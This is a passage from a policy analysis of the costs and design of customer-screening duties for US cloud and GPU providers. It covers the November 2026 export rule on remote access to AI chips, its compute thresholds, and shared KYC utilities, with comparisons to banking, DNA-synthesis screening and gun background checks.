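A neocloud needs scarce chips and loans to pay for them, and the chip supplier may influence its access to both. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in its third fiscal quarter of 2027, which ended in the fall of 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, divides this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from neoclouds and AI labs. The hyperscalers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's, but neoclouds have no such alternative and also rely on Nvidia's financial backing.

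Nvidia has been tightening its financing terms, according to Tunguz, an investor writing about the company's strategy, and the share of its sales going to neoclouds and labs fell from 45.3 to 44.1 percent in one quarter. The share may have fallen for other reasons, but if it had held steady, those buyers would have received about $1.3 billion more in equipment that quarter. Screening at all 209 GPU clouds in SemiAnalysis's count would cost far less, about $20 million a year at the Department's high estimate.

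The comparison also holds for small neoclouds. A neocloud that has borrowed $10 million to buy GPUs pays an extra $100,000 a year for each additional percentage point of interest, about as much as the Department's high estimate for the whole screening program. Lenders' views of its customers could easily change its borrowing costs by more than that.

Power is harder to compare in dollars because many neoclouds rent sites that already have a connection. Their difficulty is finding a landlord with spare power and convincing the landlord they can pay the rent for years. A hyperscaler can build its own site and wait for the connection.

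For a GPU cloud, screening is a minor obstacle compared with the cost of equipment and borrowing. It would be a larger one if i2Coalition's unnamed member was right that setup costs $1 million, but even that would be small for any neocloud with tens of millions of dollars in chips.

### Small hosts and new entrants

The case for worrying about screening is much stronger for companies that rent out ordinary servers. A small host doesn't need scarce chips, a seven-year customer contract or a large power connection. Someone can start one with a few servers in a rented rack, or by reselling another company's servers. Because so little else is needed, a compliance program could be the largest startup expense.

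Adams and Gramlich report that the median state requires $1.5 million in starting capital to open a bank and charges $3,000 in filing fees, a trivial amount beside the capital. For a small host, though, the compliance program could cost as much as the rest of the business. A founder with $100,000 could face the first-year compliance costs calculated earlier, $41,555 to $120,157, much of them before any foreign customer had paid a bill.

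Their model also explains why the same rule would remove more hosts than neoclouds. Suppose that 200 people want to start hosts, another 200 want to start neoclouds, and screening would deter a fifth of each group. If the need for chips and capital already stops three quarters of the would-be neoclouds, screening stops 10 of the remaining 50. If nothing else stops the would-be hosts, screening stops 40 of them. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero if most founders were content to serve only Americans and could confirm customers' nationality cheaply.

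A neocloud may be vulnerable as well in its first year or two, before it has signed a large contract. An experienced engineer may have to spend months on sign-up forms and document storage instead of getting the first GPUs to run reliably. A well-funded company can hire someone else for that work, but one still trying to prove itself to lenders might lose its first customers to a competitor that was ready sooner.

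This would leave foreign individuals and small firms looking for cheap American servers with fewer companies to choose from, and they might pay more. It would not noticeably increase the hyperscalers' share of total cloud spending. Counting the new hosts willing to take such customers and tracking their prices would reveal the harm much sooner than tracking the market shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

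## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

The 2024 proposal would make American cloud providers check their foreign customers. Many data center operators abroad already have a narrower duty to find out who owns the companies that rent their GPUs. This duty comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. The Bureau, the part of the Department of Commerce that issues export licenses, published it as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to public comment afterward.

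The rule closes a gap between buying chips and renting them. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau said that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But guidance of May 31, 2026, confirmed that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, even those in other countries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). An exporter therefore needed a license to ship GPUs to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent the same GPUs from a Malaysian neocloud without one.

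### When a company needs a license

A company must now get a license before it exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, if it knows they are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from a listed country. A company counts as from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The listed countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. Of those members, China matters most commercially, but the list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also includes Russia, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Venezuela.

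The requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A neocloud that buys its chips in the US and runs them there does none of these things, so it seems to be outside the rule, although the text refers to data centers "wherever located". So most of the small American hosts and neoclouds that the 2024 proposal would cover probably have no new duty. The rule adds work for foreign operators and for American companies with sites abroad.

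### The threshold in GPUs

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's figures lead to the same number, since they equate 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation on license applications. The threshold is therefore

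12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 GPUs of the B200's generation, and fewer than five of those racks would be enough to reach the threshold. The number needed will keep falling as chips get faster, unless the Bureau raises the threshold.

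The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would cost about $13.3 million to rent for a year at an assumed $2 an hour each. At that price, a small GPU cloud with $5 million in annual revenue has about 285 H100s rented out, or 38 percent of the threshold, so the company could not reach it even if all its customers were Chinese.

The threshold is still far lower than the 10^26 operations that Heim and Egan supported for thorough customer checks. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many. But Heim and Egan would count the computing a customer has used, while the Bureau counts the computing power that customers can use at one time. An operator can work out the Bureau's number on the day it signs a contract.

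### What an operator has to find out

An operator whose capacity exceeds the threshold must first find out where each customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. This is often easier than identifying beneficial owners under the 2024 proposal. A publicly traded company may have no individual who owns 25 percent of it, but the location of its headquarters is public. Chains of holding companies are just as hard to trace.

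However, the Bureau expects operators to look beyond the parent. It calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a listed country. If the robotics company in Singapore applied to a Malaysian neocloud, and a Shanghai firm controlled the holding company that owns 35 percent of the robotics company, the Bureau would expect the neocloud to discover that stake. The robotics company's 64 GPUs probably still wouldn't count toward the threshold, because its headquarters are in Singapore and a minority shareholder is not normally a parent. But if the Shanghai firm also bought the founder's 40 percent, the robotics company would have a Chinese parent and the GPUs would count.

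The safer reading is that the operator must then add up the computing power it provides to all such customers. The Bureau refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others, so the threshold might instead apply to each customer separately. On-demand rental makes the total harder to calculate. If ten Chinese-owned customers each rent 100 H100s in different weeks, the total is 100 if the operator counts the most GPUs in use at once, but 1,000 if it adds up the rentals over the year. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the main points on which companies should consider commenting.

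The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A neocloud that rents 500 H100s to Chinese-owned customers in one city and 500 in another provides 7.9 million TPP at each site, which is below the threshold, but 15.8 million if the sites are linked. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves customers from listed countries. Idle GPUs in one group can then no longer serve customers in the other, which is harder for small operators because they have fewer spare GPUs.

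Indirect access counts too, so an operator that sells through resellers needs some information about their customers. i2Coalition told the Department of Commerce, in commenting on the 2024 proposal, that resellers guard their customer lists. The operator could calculate the total without customer names if each reseller reported how much TPP it provides to companies from listed countries. The operator would still have to trust those figures, and it might need a contractual right to audit them to satisfy the Bureau.

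If a data center begins to provide more than the threshold to companies from listed countries after it has received its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, so it presumably also applies to a newcomer that buys used GPUs. Providers need to keep checking customers after sign-up, because a customer can rent more GPUs or be bought by a Chinese company halfway through a contract.

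Commercial recommender systems, such as the software online shops use to suggest products, don't trigger the license requirement. To rely on this exemption, an operator has to know what the customer is running as well as who owns the customer, because the same GPUs can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next. A contract clause limiting the customer to recommender systems would be cheap, but it would prove little unless the operator checked how the customer used the machines.

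### A way to check fewer customers

An operator can sometimes rule out the need for a license by checking only its largest customers. Let T be the total TPP at its linked sites, and V the part used by customers that it has confirmed are not from listed countries. The remaining customers can't exceed the threshold together if

T − V ≤ 12,000,000

An operator with 2,000 H100s has a T of 31.6 million, so V has to be at least 19.6 million, or about 1,241 GPUs. If one Japanese customer has a long contract for 1,300 GPUs and doesn't sublet them, carefully checking that customer is enough to show that the rest are below the threshold. An operator that rents 2,000 H100s to 500 small customers of equal size would have to check about 310 of them.

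This arithmetic favors neoclouds that depend on a few big contracts over those that sell to anyone with a payment card. How much the Bureau will expect is still unclear, since the call for robust due diligence is not limited to large customers. But operators can use the arithmetic to decide which screening work to do first.

Most operators above the threshold could afford to check every customer. Spending an hour on each of 200 corporate customers, at the $118 an hour that the Department of Commerce assumed for its 2024 proposal, would cost $23,600 for the first round. At three hours each, it would cost $70,800. An operator renting out 2,000 H100s at $2 an hour each takes in about $35 million a year, so the higher figure is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Legal advice, tracking software and repeat checks would add to this. The larger financial risk is losing a big customer or access to new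 chips.

### Who finds the case and who decides it

The Bureau reviews license applications case by case. This resembles government-side assessment, but the government judges only the cases that companies bring to it:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Trace each customer's owners and ultimate parent | The data center operator, with help from its resellers |
| Add up the TPP provided to companies from listed countries | The operator |
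| Find out whether new chips are for such a data center | The chip supplier, which has to ask the operator |
| Apply for a license for new chips | The exporter or whoever else supplies them |
| Apply for a license after a change of use | The owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips |
| Grant or refuse the license | The Bureau |

The operator therefore still bears most of the per-customer cost. The Bureau takes over the final judgment, which depends on intelligence about Chinese companies and is the part of screening a small neocloud is least able to do. This helps the neocloud, but only after it has done nearly all the screening itself.

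An operator can't avoid the duty by not asking questions. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from willful avoidance of the facts. An operator that ignores a customer's obvious Chinese parent is in the same legal position as one that has read the ownership chart. The definition gives less guidance in doubtful cases, such as when a customer answers some questions about its owners and refuses others. A small operator without an export lawyer may turn such a customer away.

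A data center that was already providing more than the threshold to companies from listed countries before the rule was published must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", which could leave a GPU cloud unable to replace its chips. Applying by the deadline is not enough, and exporters already report that reviews are taking longer, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

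The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, which is only 29 days before the licensing deadline. An operator can't count on its objections leading to changes in time, so small firms that want a clearer method of counting have to prepare to comply with the current text even if they submit comments against it.

The legal status of past rentals is also uncertain. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data center operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using chips they already had. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the Bureau's old position on cloud computing may now need a lawyer to review what it did before November.

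The rule's origin may make such questions harder to answer. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but the Bureau's staff will have to interpret and enforce it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Bureau has published answers to frequently asked questions, which will probably matter most to firms that can't afford much outside advice.

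### Smaller operators in five countries

Operators with fewer than about 760 H100s, or 333 B200s, can't exceed the threshold unless their sites are linked to someone else's. They need only count their own chips. The Department of Commerce did not include such relief for small firms in its 2024 proposal, but relief is easier to justify in a rule about AI training than in one about hacking. A Chinese company could get around the threshold by renting 300 GPUs from each of several unconnected operators, none of which would see the total, although running one large training job across separate providers would be slow and awkward.

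Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. The Bureau considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The threshold doesn't help small operators here, so a supplier seems to need a license even to send 16 GPUs to a Malaysian host for Malaysian customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

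The five-country requirement excludes chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US, provided that the supplier meets certain reporting conditions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan. The exclusion applies regardless of size, so a small American neocloud opening a site in Singapore can qualify, just as Microsoft can. The reporting is mostly a fixed cost, so it burdens suppliers with few American buyers the most. The Bureau also warns that its reporting instructions may change, so suppliers have to keep checking them.

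The exclusion covers only the requirement tied to the five countries. An American hyperscaler in Singapore would still need a license for new chips if it knew that the data center would provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

The exclusion gives American companies an advantage over local rivals that has little to do with the cost of screening. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud and an American one both want 256 GPUs for sites on the same street, and neither has any Chinese customers. The American company's supplier can ship and report, but the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply and wait, and the neocloud may be paying for its site in the meantime. A customer that needs GPUs next month will probably choose the American company, even if the Malaysian one has checked its customers more thoroughly.

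Local firms could respond by renting facilities to American neoclouds, but they would then no longer compete as cloud providers. The small operators in these countries most likely to be harmed are therefore those that want to own their GPUs, including those with only domestic business.

The Bureau has reasons for treating the countries differently. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, Stan reports. An American parent company also gives US authorities someone to penalize at home if chips go missing. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of risk. A license system that favored operators with a good record of checking customers would reward screening directly, and a careful Malaysian firm could qualify.

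### Screening by chip suppliers

A chip supplier can't tell from an order form whether a neocloud has Chinese customers. Because the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows, the supplier has a strong reason to ask for the neocloud's customer list, or at least a signed statement of how much computing power goes to companies from listed countries. The neocloud therefore faces its supplier's screening requirements as well as the government's, and a cautious supplier may ask for more than the law requires.

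Several companies may ask a neocloud for the same information, because a chip often passes from its designer to a server maker and then to a distributor before it reaches the data center. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule still applies to US chips built into foreign-made products, and that knowledge at any point in the supply chain matters. A server maker outside the US therefore can't leave the questions to the chip designer. Each supplier may send the neocloud its own form, with its own definitions of ownership and schedule for updates.

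Duplicating the assessment adds some protection because the neocloud has to satisfy every supplier in the chain. But if each supplier accepts the same signed statement from the neocloud without checking it, a false statement will get past all of them.

Small neoclouds have little power to negotiate with chip suppliers. A company spending billions of dollars on GPUs can offer its supplier an auditor's certificate instead of its customers' names. A small neocloud that depends on the supplier for scarce chips, and perhaps for financing, may have to hand over its customer list, although it has the same reason as a reseller to keep the list private. A standard statement giving only totals by country would protect the names and, if all suppliers accepted it, save the neocloud from filling in several forms.

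Customer checks were already a condition of some chip sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licenses for these chips, but it now considers applications case by case if they meet certain conditions, including know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access.

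The January conditions apply to companies that choose to seek a license, so an exporter can weigh the cost of the checks against a particular sale and turn the sale down. The November rule affects more companies, because an operator above the threshold has to investigate its customers even to learn that it doesn't need a license. A neocloud with 2,000 H100s and no Chinese customers would never apply to the Bureau, but it would still have to be able to show its suppliers why it didn't need a license.

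## Sharing customer checks between firms

A small neocloud may have to answer the same questions about its customers for several chip suppliers, and those customers answer them again for every other provider they use. Checking each customer once and sharing the result with many firms would remove much of this repetition. Banks have tried this through KYC utilities. CGAP's *KYC Utilities and Beyond* describes these as typically commercial providers or industry bodies that store customers' identity data. Several utilities failed because they cost too much or attracted too few users. Sharing checks also does little to reduce fixed costs, the main problem for a small GPU cloud.

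### Singapore's abandoned utility

In 2017 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, began work with local and foreign banks on a utility for checking corporate customers. The utility would have collected and validated documents in one place and compared names with sanctions lists, according to Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022). The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project* gives three reasons for the utility: criminals could exploit one bank's ignorance of what another knew, banks were duplicating work, and customers had to supply the same information repeatedly.

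The project stopped in November 2018. In *Singapore FinTech*, Menon (2018), the authority's head, explained that the utility would have cost more than it saved the banks. Vixio reports that costs overran in all three main areas: building the platform, moving old customer records into it, and changing each bank's own technology and routines. IBS Intelligence's *The rise of the KYC Utility*, by the head of a company that sells KYC software, cites the banks' own report that integration made up over a third of the project's costs. Adding more banks doesn't spread that cost, because each one has to connect its own systems.

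Singapore had much more success with individuals. Its MyInfo service lets a bank, with the customer's consent, fetch personal data that government agencies have verified. By the time the corporate project stopped, more than 20 financial institutions were using MyInfo for over 110 services, and Vixio reports that application times sometimes fell by 80 percent. The government already held the data, so the banks didn't have to pay anyone to collect it. An American cloud provider would need a similar service in each of its foreign customers' countries, and it would still have to trace the owners of companies.

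The banks' association concluded that a new attempt should start smaller and treat different groups of customers separately. A year later, the regulator planned to try again, according to East & Partners' *BIS and MAS to work on centralised know-your-customer project* (2019).

### Invidem

Six large Nordic banks set up a joint company in 2019 to handle customer data on large and medium-sized businesses, according to Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019). Fintech News Baltic reported that they agreed to invest equal amounts. The banks needed European Commission approval under EU merger rules because they were taking joint control of a new company.

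The company, later named Invidem, gathered information from company registers, stock exchanges and the businesses themselves, then verified it and sold it to banks, according to BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage for new*. In The Paypers' *Advancing modern financial crime prevention with KYC utilities*, its chief executive called the information it supplied "generic", so each bank presumably still had to ask further questions and judge the customer's risk.

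The banks had planned to launch Invidem in 2020, but it opened in September 2021. It gained its first client from outside the six owners only in April 2022, according to Constantinovici (2022), in *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*. The company appears to have closed since. It is unclear how much it saved its owners or why it closed, though slow sales to other banks probably contributed.

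By a rough calculation, the banks that owned Invidem would have had to reuse 16,000 customer records a year to cover its staff costs alone, or about 2,700 for each bank. Invidem had about 40 employees, who would have cost $4 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each. The cheapest reviews in the survey of global banks that i2Coalition cited cost $500, and the calculation assumes that each reused record saved half of that. Large banks could probably reuse 2,700 records a year each.

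Small cloud providers could not fund a utility with Invidem's staff cost. If all 209 GPU clouds in SemiAnalysis's count verified 100 foreign customers a year at the Department of Commerce's estimate of $38.94 each, they would spend about $814,000 in total. That is a fifth of Invidem's assumed staff cost, so the utility would lose money even if it eliminated every check and providers paid it everything they saved. A cloud utility would have to be much smaller and more automated, or serve many more firms.

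### India's central registry

India requires financial firms to upload the KYC records they collect to a central registry, and other firms can subscribe to retrieve them, according to CERSAI's *Central KYC Records Registry* (2021). Each customer gets a 14-digit number linked to their record. In November 2015, the government authorized CERSAI, an existing registry of lenders' claims on property, to run the KYC registry, according to the country's pension regulator, PFRDA. The KYC registry opened for individuals in July 2016 and for companies in April 2021.

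The financial firms pay for this. IAMAI, an Indian internet industry association, complains that the firms supply the whole database and must also pay to upload records, with money deposited in advance. The charges may be small, though. At the launch, an executive put the average cost of an upload, download or update at around one rupee, or about one US cent, according to Surepass' *What is CKYCRR*. That covers handling the record, but the first firm still has to pay for checking the customer.

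The registry has probably lasted mainly because participation is compulsory. A voluntary utility has little to offer its first members because it holds few records, but India's registry grows whenever a financial firm takes on a new customer. In April 2026, India's central bank extended the registry's use by making it the primary method for checking merchants who sign up with payment aggregators, which process payments for many shops, according to Angel One's *RBI Makes CKYCR Mandatory for Merchant Onboarding, Tightens Rules for Payment Aggregators* (2026).

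A cheap record is useful only if the first firm checked the customer properly. javajack's *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, an unofficial list of the registry's notices, includes one from November 2025 on "data hygiene", which suggests that bad records were still a concern after nine years. A search takes about 0.2 seconds and returns details such as the customer's name, age and photograph and the documents on file. A firm can use these to identify the customer, but it must still decide whether to accept the business.

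### Who is liable for a borrowed check

US banking rules let a bank rely on identification work by another financial institution. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* lists the conditions:

- The customer has an account or similar relationship with the other institution, or is opening one.
- Relying on that institution is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution has to run an anti-money-laundering program and has a federal financial regulator.
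- It signs a contract to certify every year that it has implemented its program and will carry out the steps the bank is relying on.

A bank can instead use an agent, such as a car dealer that arranges loans for it. The agent doesn't need a federal regulator, but the bank remains responsible for the agent's mistakes. FinCEN's *Guidance on Customer Identification Regulations Financial Crimes Enforcement Network FAQs*, issued jointly with the banking agencies, contrasts this with reliance, which implies that a bank meeting all the reliance conditions is not automatically responsible for the other institution's errors.

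A utility like Invidem, which only gathers and sells information, would probably not count as a regulated financial institution in the US, so a bank using it would stay liable. FinCEN takes a similar position on digital certificates, which let a customer prove an identity that a third party has verified. The bank must make sure that the third party was as thorough as the bank would have been, so it needs staff who can judge the third party's methods.

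A bank can rely on another firm's checks only for identification, so even with full reliance it must still report suspicious activity and obey sanctions. Under FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), examiners also assess each bank's own program, which must suit its size and type of business.

The banking rule as written would not work for cloud companies, because they have no equivalent regulator and no general duty to run an anti-money-laundering program. A cloud version would have to specify whose checks a provider may rely on. The robotics company in Singapore already rents storage from a hyperscaler, so the small neocloud could rely on the hyperscaler's check. But the hyperscaler would have to sign yearly certifications for a competitor, and it has little reason to do so unless the neocloud pays or the government requires it.

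### When a shared check saves money

Suppose that checking a foreign company takes an hour. Collecting the documents takes 10 minutes, verifying them and tracing the owners takes 30, and judging the risk and recording the decision takes 20. A second provider saves 10 minutes if it receives only the documents, and 40 if it can also accept the first provider's verification and ownership tracing.

A 40-minute check costs about $79 at the Department of Commerce's rate of $118 an hour. A civil penalty under the 2024 proposal could reach $250,000, which is what a provider would save by skipping about 3,200 checks. A provider that stays liable for someone else's mistakes might sensibly repeat the work, unless it believes that fewer than one in 3,200 shared results would lead to such a penalty. The savings from sharing can therefore depend more on clear legal protection than on good software. KPMG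 helped build a prototype in Singapore that shared customer information through a blockchain, but each institution would still have done its own due diligence on that information.

The other requirement is that customers use several providers. The yearly saving for the industry, before paying for the shared service, is

Saving = M × (k − 1) × s

where M is the number of different customers, k is the average number of participating providers that each customer uses, and s is the saving each time a provider reuses a check. Somebody has to do the first check, so only the other k − 1 can be reused. With 10,000 new customers a year, the formula gives:

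| Providers per customer (k) | Sharing documents only | Sharing the verified result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $39,000 | $157,000 |
| 3 | $393,000 | $1.57 million |

A service costing $1 million a year would pay for itself only if each customer used three providers and those providers accepted the verified result.

Competition between utilities makes k smaller. Each of the early utilities had its own member banks, so the banks in each one had fewer customers in common and fewer chances to reuse a check, according to Fenergo's *KYC Utilities*. The data companies Refinitiv and Bloomberg decided to withdraw their shared KYC services. A-Team Insight reports that Refinitiv's was believed to suffer from low take-up and high overhead. A single utility would avoid dividing the members, but providers unhappy with its prices would have nowhere else to go.

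A small provider might gain very little even from a successful utility, because most of its costs are fixed. By the Department's figures, verifying 100 foreign accounts costs $3,894 a year, only 6 to 21 percent of the provider's total. Connecting to the utility would add another fixed cost, and if that exceeded $3,894 a year, the provider would do better to check its customers itself.

### Free screening software for DNA companies

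Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem with fixed costs. They compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins to avoid supplying someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. This takes specialist software and a database that biologists keep up to date. A company filling a few orders a week needs nearly the same database as one filling thousands.

Two nonprofits have taken on much of that work. IBBIS, a biosecurity organization based in Geneva, released the Common Mechanism, free open-source software that a company runs on its own computers. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, built a free online service. It encrypts each order before comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences, so the company doesn't reveal what its customer is buying and SecureDNA doesn't reveal the list.

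Both tools mainly check the order, not the customer. When a tool flags an order, the company still has to find out who placed it, ask what it is for and decide whether to fill it. A small company may have nobody qualified to do this. The tools therefore cover much of F but leave most of v to the company, while a bank utility does roughly the opposite.

Donors have to keep paying, however. If the money ran out, a company using open-source software could keep screening customers for a while with an aging database, but one that depended on an online service would lose its screening as soon as the service closed.

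A nonprofit could do the same for cloud companies by maintaining a model CIP, a sign-up form that collects the required details, and software for checking lists. Providers could share these without revealing customers' names, so there would be little risk to privacy or competition. The work would be easier than screening DNA because no one would have to decide which sequences are dangerous. But the government would have to accept the model program, because much of the saving would disappear if every provider still had to pay a lawyer to confirm that it was adequate.

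### What small cloud providers could share

Different providers would gain from sharing different things. In the invented example used earlier, a screening program costs $100,000 a year plus $50 per customer, and the small GPU cloud and the small host each take in $5 million. Suppose that a shared program cuts the fixed cost by half, and that a shared verification service lets a provider look up half its customers for $5 each instead of checking them for $50:

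| Provider | No sharing | Shared program | Shared verification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPU cloud, 200 customers | $110,000 | $60,000 | $105,500 | $55,500 |
| Small host, 20,000 customers | $1,100,000 | $1,050,000 | $650,000 | $600,000 |

The GPU cloud would benefit from a shared program but would gain almost nothing from shared verification. The host needs shared verification, which would reduce its screening cost from 22 to 13 percent of revenue. Many hosts still couldn't afford 13 percent, so they would probably want automated checks for new customers as well.

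Small providers could buy both from one independent company. If 50 of them split the cost of the $1 million system that i2Coalition's member described, each would pay $20,000 toward building it, plus the cost of connecting it to its own sign-up process. Singapore's experience is a reason to keep that connection simple. Sending applicants to a web page that returns a yes or no would be much cheaper than using software that has to exchange data with every provider's customer records.

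Many resellers have a supplier with a screening program, and the 2024 proposal would have let them adopt that program. They would save more if the supplier also ran the checks. Adding the reseller's customers would cost the supplier little because it has already built the forms and storage.

### Depending on a competitor

A supplier that checks a reseller's customers learns who they are and how fast the reseller is growing. The supplier often sells to the same market and could offer the best customers a lower price. The reseller could demand a contract that keeps the names from the supplier's sales staff, but would have trouble proving a breach. A safer option would be for an independent company to verify each customer and give the supplier only a customer number and confirmation of the check. The supplier could use the number to report abuse without knowing whose account it was, and the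 independent company could compare the name with government lists.

The reseller may also find it hard to change suppliers. If the supplier keeps the verification records, a reseller with 5,000 foreign customers would have to spend about $195,000, at the Department's rate, to verify them again after switching. The supplier could then raise its prices by nearly that much before the reseller had a reason to switch. A right to take the records would largely solve this, if the new supplier could legally rely on them.

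An independent service doesn't entirely remove the problem, because its largest customers or owners may control it. Invidem's six founders were all big banks, and smaller banks could join only as customers. If hyperscalers owned a similar service for cloud firms, they could choose to charge a flat yearly fee, which would cost them almost nothing per check, instead of the per-check fee that suits small firms.

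Sharing also changes how likely a mistaken approval is and how many providers it affects. In the earlier example, a malicious applicant had a 10 percent chance of passing any one check. With ten independent providers, the applicant had about a 65 percent chance of passing at least one check and almost no chance of passing all ten. If the providers share one result, the chance that any of them accepts the applicant falls to 10 percent, but an applicant who passes can open an account with all ten. On average, one provider accepts the applicant in either case.

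A shared check therefore protects better than separate checks against a hacker who needs a single server, but worse against someone who wants to rent GPUs from many providers at once or move to another whenever one closes their account. The service could limit the damage by warning every provider as soon as one reported abuse. It would also notice someone applying repeatedly under slightly different names, which ten separate providers might each miss.

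An honest company that one provider wrongly rejects today can apply to another, but a shared rejection would shut it out of every participating provider. Small foreign firms with short histories or unfamiliar documents would be the most likely to be wrongly rejected, and small neoclouds often depend on their business. A shared service would need a quick appeal process with a person who can read the documents, which would add to its fees.

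## Letting a government agency decide on the customer

A shared service can tell a provider who a customer is, but the provider still has to decide whether to accept them. A government agency could make that decision instead. American gun shops have worked this way since 1998. The shop collects the buyer's details, the FBI or a state agency decides whether the buyer may have a gun, and the shop follows that decision. Copying this for cloud customers would be difficult, because the FBI relies on records that American authorities already keep, and they have no comparable records on foreign companies.

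### Background checks at gun shops

A gun buyer fills in a federal form and shows identification. The dealer then requests a check through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS). In some states the request goes to a state agency instead of the FBI. In Washington, for example, all dealers must use the Washington State Patrol's system, according to the agency's *Firearms Background Check Annual Report 2025* (2025).

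According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the search uses the buyer's name and description. If it finds a possible match, the FBI checks whether the record belongs to the buyer and whether it bars the purchase. The Congressional Research Service lists four possible responses to the dealer: proceed, denied, delayed, and canceled. A check is canceled when the dealer supplied too little information.

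NICS processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). Many of these were for permits. The trade association NSSF (2026) adjusts the count to track sales more closely, which lowered the December 2025 figure from 2.22 million to 1.59 million. More than 90 percent of checks produce an answer within minutes, according to *Background Check Procedures*, a guide by the gun-control group Giffords. The FBI doesn't charge dealers for checks, but some states that run their own charge a fee.

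The businesses that use the system are often very small. ATF, the agency that licenses gun sellers, counts 46,072 dealers and 5,929 pawnbrokers in its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. Even if they made all 25 million checks, each would average only about nine a week. A shop that size could not keep criminal records for the whole country or interpret them. For example, a conviction for misdemeanor assault may bar a buyer only if the victim was a relative or partner, and the record often omits that relationship. The FBI then has to ask the court or the local police.

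Central checking also keeps a barred buyer from succeeding by trying one shop after another, since every shop's request is checked against the same records. Cloud providers that judge customers separately lack this protection. But federal law does not require unlicensed private sellers to run checks, so a barred buyer can go to one of them. Similarly, a barred cloud customer could go to a foreign provider outside the American rules.

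### Late and wrong answers

If the FBI has not answered a background check request after three business days, federal law usually lets the gun dealer complete the sale. Giffords, citing FBI figures, reports that 258,608 checks in 2025 took longer than that, and that the FBI reported no final result for almost 74 percent of them. In 2022, delayed checks were more than four times as likely as the average check to involve a buyer whom the law barred.

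Some gun dealers, including Walmart, refuse to sell a gun until they get an answer from the background check. Several states have changed the deadline for that answer. Virginia allows five business days, California allows 30 days, and Colorado makes the dealer wait until the check is finished. In 2023, the FBI sent ATF 3,139 denials in which the buyer might already have had the gun.

A similar deadline would be less dangerous with some cloud customers, because a provider can cut off access remotely. Someone training a large AI model needs the GPUs for weeks, so a denial on the tenth day would still stop most of the work. But a hacker who needs a server for an afternoon would finish long before then. An agency could therefore let customers start with a small amount of computing power and strict limits on network traffic while it decides.

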